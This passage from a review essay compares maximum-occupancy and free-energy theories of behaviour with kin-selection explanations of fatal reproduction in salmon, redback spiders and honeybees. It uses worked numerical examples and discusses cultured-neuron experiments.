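Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, propose maximum occupancy as an explanation of behaviour in general. If an animal has separate rewards for food, water and safety, something has to decide between them, something else has to control that decision, and so on. They end this regress with one permanent objective, a wide variety of future paths. Thirst is a temporary drive that serves the objective, and walking to a particular well is a temporary goal that serves the drive. Pain and fatigue signal that the animal is approaching a state it can't leave. They acknowledge that survival could also be the permanent objective.

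The evidence Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite includes rats that explored mazes when they could have stayed in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish that kept swimming although every place was equally rewarding. They also cite monkeys that gave up some of their reward for information they couldn't use. In mice exploring an open arena, spontaneous releases of dopamine made the mice more likely to repeat the movement they were making at the time, and made their later sequences of movements more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that dopamine might signal how unlikely an action was, which is the reward −ln π(*a* | *s*) in their theory.

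These observations fit maximum occupancy, but most also fit curiosity or a preference for novelty, and the monkeys' choices look more like a desire for information. Moreno-Bote and colleagues don't fit their model to any of the data, and the experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues were all simulations. The review lists choosing between theories as an open problem and suggests looking at extreme cases. For example, a maximum-occupancy gambler who found a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets should keep playing forever.

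A less extreme test could use a maze. Suppose an animal chooses between a chamber with four exits and a chamber with two, and every exit leads to the same place. If β is 0, the odds in favour of the first chamber are (4/2)^γ, so the animal should choose it 65% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 67% if γ is 0.99. The prediction depends much more on what counts as an action than on γ, which sets how far ahead the animal looks. If ten other ways of moving through each chamber also count, the figure drops to 53%. An experimenter would have to decide what counts before seeing the animal's choices.

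### Neurons that learned to play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) tested surprise avoidance in cultured neurons by connecting them to a game like Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*). Each electrode array held about a million cells, taken from rodent embryos or grown from human stem cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an article on the ethics of this work. One group of electrodes delivered signals from the game, and activity at another group moved the paddle. After a missed ball, the culture received unpredictable stimulation. If neurons reorganise themselves to avoid surprise, they should miss less often, and Kagan and colleagues report that their cultures did learn.

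A simpler explanation might also work. Random stimulation after a miss could disrupt the activity that led to it, while activity that led to a hit would continue undisturbed. The culture would then gradually hit the ball more often, even if it predicted nothing. One could test this by comparing unpredictable bursts with regular ones of the same strength. If surprise drives the learning, the regular bursts should produce much less of it.

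The word "sentience" in the title also suggests more than the result supports. Hitting a ball more often shows that the cells respond usefully to signals, but not that they feel anything.

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) is about perception instead of action. Two hidden sources determined the patterns of stimulation a culture of neurons received. In earlier experiments of this kind, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source, although the electrodes delivered a mixture of both.

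A made-up example shows why this resembles inference. Suppose two sources are each on half the time, and an electrode copies source A 75% of the time and source B otherwise. When the electrode is active, source A is on with probability 87.5% and source B with probability 62.5%. A neuron that combines many such signals can respond almost as if it received source A alone. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the 2023 work the most direct evidence yet that cultures perform variational Bayesian inference.

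Friston is a co-author of both studies, so neither is an independent test of his theory. Moreno-Bote and colleagues doubt that an isolated brain in a dish has much relevance to cognition. This criticism applies less to the Pong culture, because its activity affected what it sensed next. But the laboratory kept the cells alive whether they hit the ball or missed it, so avoiding surprise did not help them survive.

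The result may not extend to whole animals either. Kutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which mice sought out highly variable sights and sounds, and this preference lasted or grew with familiarity. A free-energy theorist could reply that mice expect variety, but Sun and Firestone's objection to such expectations would apply too.

### Dying to leave descendants

Some animals do things that reliably kill them. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually leaves her barbed sting in its skin and dies from the injury. A male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and she often eats him. The biologist Maydianne Andrade reported in 1996 that males that were eaten mated for longer and fertilised more eggs than those that survived.

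A survival-reward agent in the salmon's position would stay at sea. So would an empowerment agent or a maximum-occupancy agent that looked far enough ahead, because neither objective rewards spawning. Ashby avoided this problem by excluding behaviour that serves to continue the species.

Natural selection explains these cases without treating survival as the goal. A gene spreads if its carriers leave more copies of it than carriers of the alternatives leave of theirs. How long a carrier lives matters only if it affects the number of copies. Suppose a salmon that spends all its reserves on spawning lays 3,000 eggs and dies. Another holds some back, lays 2,000 eggs each time it spawns and has a 10% chance each time of surviving to spawn again. Its average total is 2,000/0.9, or about 2,200 eggs, so genes for the fatal strategy spread. If the chance of surviving to spawn again were above one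 third, holding back would produce more eggs.

The same reasoning applies to the spider. Suppose a male who escapes fertilises 100 eggs and has a 10% chance of finding another female and fertilising 100 more. He fertilises 110 eggs on average. If being eaten lets him fertilise 150, a gene for the somersault will spread.

A honeybee worker rarely has offspring of her own, so her sacrifice needs a different explanation. William Hamilton provided one in 1964. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

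$$rb > c,$$

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relatives gain and *r* measures how closely they are related. For ordinary full siblings, *r* is one half. An animal that would have had two more offspring can die to save its siblings if they then have six extra offspring between them, because half of six is more than two. The same gain to first cousins, for whom *r* is one eighth, would not be enough.

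A worker bee loses few offspring by dying, so *c* is small. She also loses the chance to do more work for the colony, which reduces *b*. Natural selection can still favor stinging if it helps to save a colony that will produce new queens, and the bee doesn't have to know this.

### Adding death to the expected states

A defender of the free-energy principle can reply that a species' expected states include fatal ones. A salmon expects to swim upriver and die, so staying at sea would be surprising. Metamorphosis is normal for a caterpillar for the same reason, because the distribution of expected states covers the whole life cycle.

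The difficulty is deciding which salmon the expectations should be based on. In a stable population, a female that lays 3,000 eggs leaves two surviving adults on average, and the other 2,998 offspring die before they can breed. If the expectations reflect salmon in general, dying young carries almost no surprise and surviving to spawn carries 7.3 nats of surprise, so a fish that avoided surprise would die young rather than survive to spawn.

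Counting only the fish that spawn solves this, but then reproduction has already determined the expectations used to calculate surprise. The theory can still predict that the next generation will swim upriver, but assuming that salmon behave like their parents gives the same prediction.

A record of what each species usually does doesn't explain why one dies after spawning and another doesn't. The egg calculation gives a reason, and it predicts that fish should put less into each spawning where they have a better chance of returning to spawn again. A biologist could test this in populations whose behaviour hasn't yet been recorded. The free-energy account could be made to fit either result by changing the expected states.

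### Making the lineage the survivor

Another reply is that the lineage persists, while individuals are temporary parts of it. Free-energy theorists can support this with a mathematical similarity between selection and learning. If half of a population has three offspring each and the other half has one, and offspring resemble their parents, the first type makes up 75% of the next generation. A Bayesian who gave two hypotheses equal probability, then saw evidence three times as likely under the first, would also give the first a probability of 75%. One can therefore describe a population as updating its beliefs about which type suits the environment.

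But the calculation starts from the numbers of offspring. It doesn't show why a spider that gets eaten fertilises more eggs, or whether it will do so in a new environment. Biologists would have to find that out first, and could then predict the change in the population without mentioning beliefs.

The reply is most convincing for honeybees. A colony regulates its temperature, stores food and outlives its workers, so a worker's death may be more like an animal's loss of a skin cell than an animal's death. If the colony is the agent, bees should defend the nest more readily when the colony has more to lose. This prediction is not fitted to the bees' behaviour if the researcher chooses the colony as the agent before observing that behaviour.

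Even so, the members of a colony don't all have the same interests. Suppose a queen has mated equally with ten males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but her average relatedness to other workers' sons is only 0.15. Hamilton's reasoning predicts that workers should prevent one another from reproducing, and honeybee workers do eat eggs that other workers lay. If the queen had mated with only one male, workers would be more closely related to other workers' sons, at 0.375, and would no longer have this reason to eat the eggs. The objective of keeping the lineage alive doesn't distinguish between the queen's sons and workers' sons, because either can continue it.

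Kutscher and colleagues similarly move from individuals to a larger group, suggesting that each fly keeps to one way of exploring because the population then covers more possibilities. To predict this in advance, one would need a reason why parents of varied offspring leave more descendants. For example, if different places have food in different years, a parent whose offspring all search the same way may lose them all in a bad year. One could then predict more variety among flies from unpredictable environments.

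### Counting other animals' paths

The maximum occupancy objective can directly include other animals. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent with a pet that moved at random. The agent could use a lever in one corner to open or close a fence. When closed, the fence kept the pet on one side but didn't restrict the agent. The pet's position was part of the agent's state, so β determined how much the agent valued the pet's unpredictable movements.

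When β was 0, the fence was open about half the time, because using the lever was just another way for the agent to vary its actions. When β was 1, the agent almost always left the fence open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions so that the pet has more freedom.

The agent gives up very little by never using the lever. If the corner allows four movements as well as the lever, the agent loses at most 0.22 nats of action entropy for each step it spends there. The agent also values the pet's unpredictability, regardless of what the pet wants. A pet that walked the same route to its food every day would add nothing to the agent's objective, however much it needed the food.

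Whether such an agent would die for others depends on what counts after its death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote give every dead state a value of zero, and under that rule the agent has no reason to save anyone at the cost of its life. Suppose instead that other animals' movements continue to count. The agent has nine actions at every step, and by dying it can save *k* animals that also move in nine equally likely ways. It loses ln 9 nats per step and gains *k*β ln 9, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if

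$$\beta k > 1.$$

With β at 1, the agent would die for two animals, and with β at 0.3, for four. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule with β in place of relatedness, except that β is the same for every unpredictable thing in the agent's state. The agent would therefore value a sister, a stranger and a leaf blowing at random to one of nine places equally.

A modeller could weight each animal's movements by its relatedness to the agent and exclude the movements of leaves. The agent would then favour sisters over strangers, but only because the modeller had copied that preference from Hamilton's rule. It would still value unpredictable movements instead of the offspring counted in Hamilton's rule, so it would die as readily for a sterile worker as for a future queen that was equally related to it and moved just as unpredictably.
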